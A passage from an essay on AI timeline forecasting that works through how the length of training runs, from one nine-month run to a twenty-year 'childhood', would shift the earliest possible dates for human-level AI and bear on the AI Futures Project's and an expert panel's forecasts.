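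The remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, general ability follows research ability closely. Someone who thinks an AI must first gather experience in law, management and medicine could accept 2027 as the date for AI that can do research and still forecast 2050 for general ability.

### Three training times from January 2027

To see how much training time could change these dates, suppose that on 1 January 2027 a developer has all the chips and ideas it needs for human-level AI, and only the training remains. Suppose also that earlier training doesn't count and that the system is ready as soon as training ends.

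| Training still needed | Earliest date | Time saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|
| One nine-month run | October 2027 | 4.5 months |
| Three nine-month runs, one after another | April 2029 | 13.5 months |
| A childhood of 20 years that nothing can speed up | January 2047 | 10 years |

At present rates of progress, a training run longer than about nine months doesn't make economic sense. A nine-month run starting in January 2027 would leave three months for AI to surpass top experts before 2028. If a Superhuman AI Researcher also needed a nine-month run starting that January, it could not arrive in February or July 2027, though a run that began in May 2026 could still meet the February date.

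Developers would need three training runs if each model had to help design the next. The first might produce the Automated Coder in October 2027, the second the Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2028, and the third an AI better than top experts in April 2029. That schedule would rule out both of the AI Futures Project's headline forecasts but would barely affect the panel's. The schedule is probably too slow, since developers can plan one run while another is in progress, and faster research should make shorter runs worthwhile.

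The twenty-year childhood would rule out all the dates the AI Futures Project expects and the updated dates from Davidson's model. It would also conflict with part of the panel's forecasts, because their medians of 2047 and 2050 leave substantial probability on earlier dates. If the experts' probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050, they give AGI about a 43% chance of arriving before 2047, assuming it comes this century. Half of the superforecasters' probability falls by the end of 2047. Any panelist who came to believe that a twenty-year childhood was unavoidable would have to give up all the probability before January 2047 and move their median later.

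January 2047 would be the earliest date for human-level AI even if every other problem were already solved. If researchers needed until 2035 to find the right learning algorithm, the 20-year childhood would end in 2055. But if the system could gather experience as fast as an AlphaStar agent did, the childhood would take less than two days, and the date would depend almost entirely on when researchers found the algorithm.

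The length of an ordinary training run matters more to forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. A nine-month run would take up most of the time left before the end of 2027, so halving it could decide whether a forecast for that year comes true. For someone who expects human-level AI in 2050, the 4.5 months saved are less than 2% of the wait.
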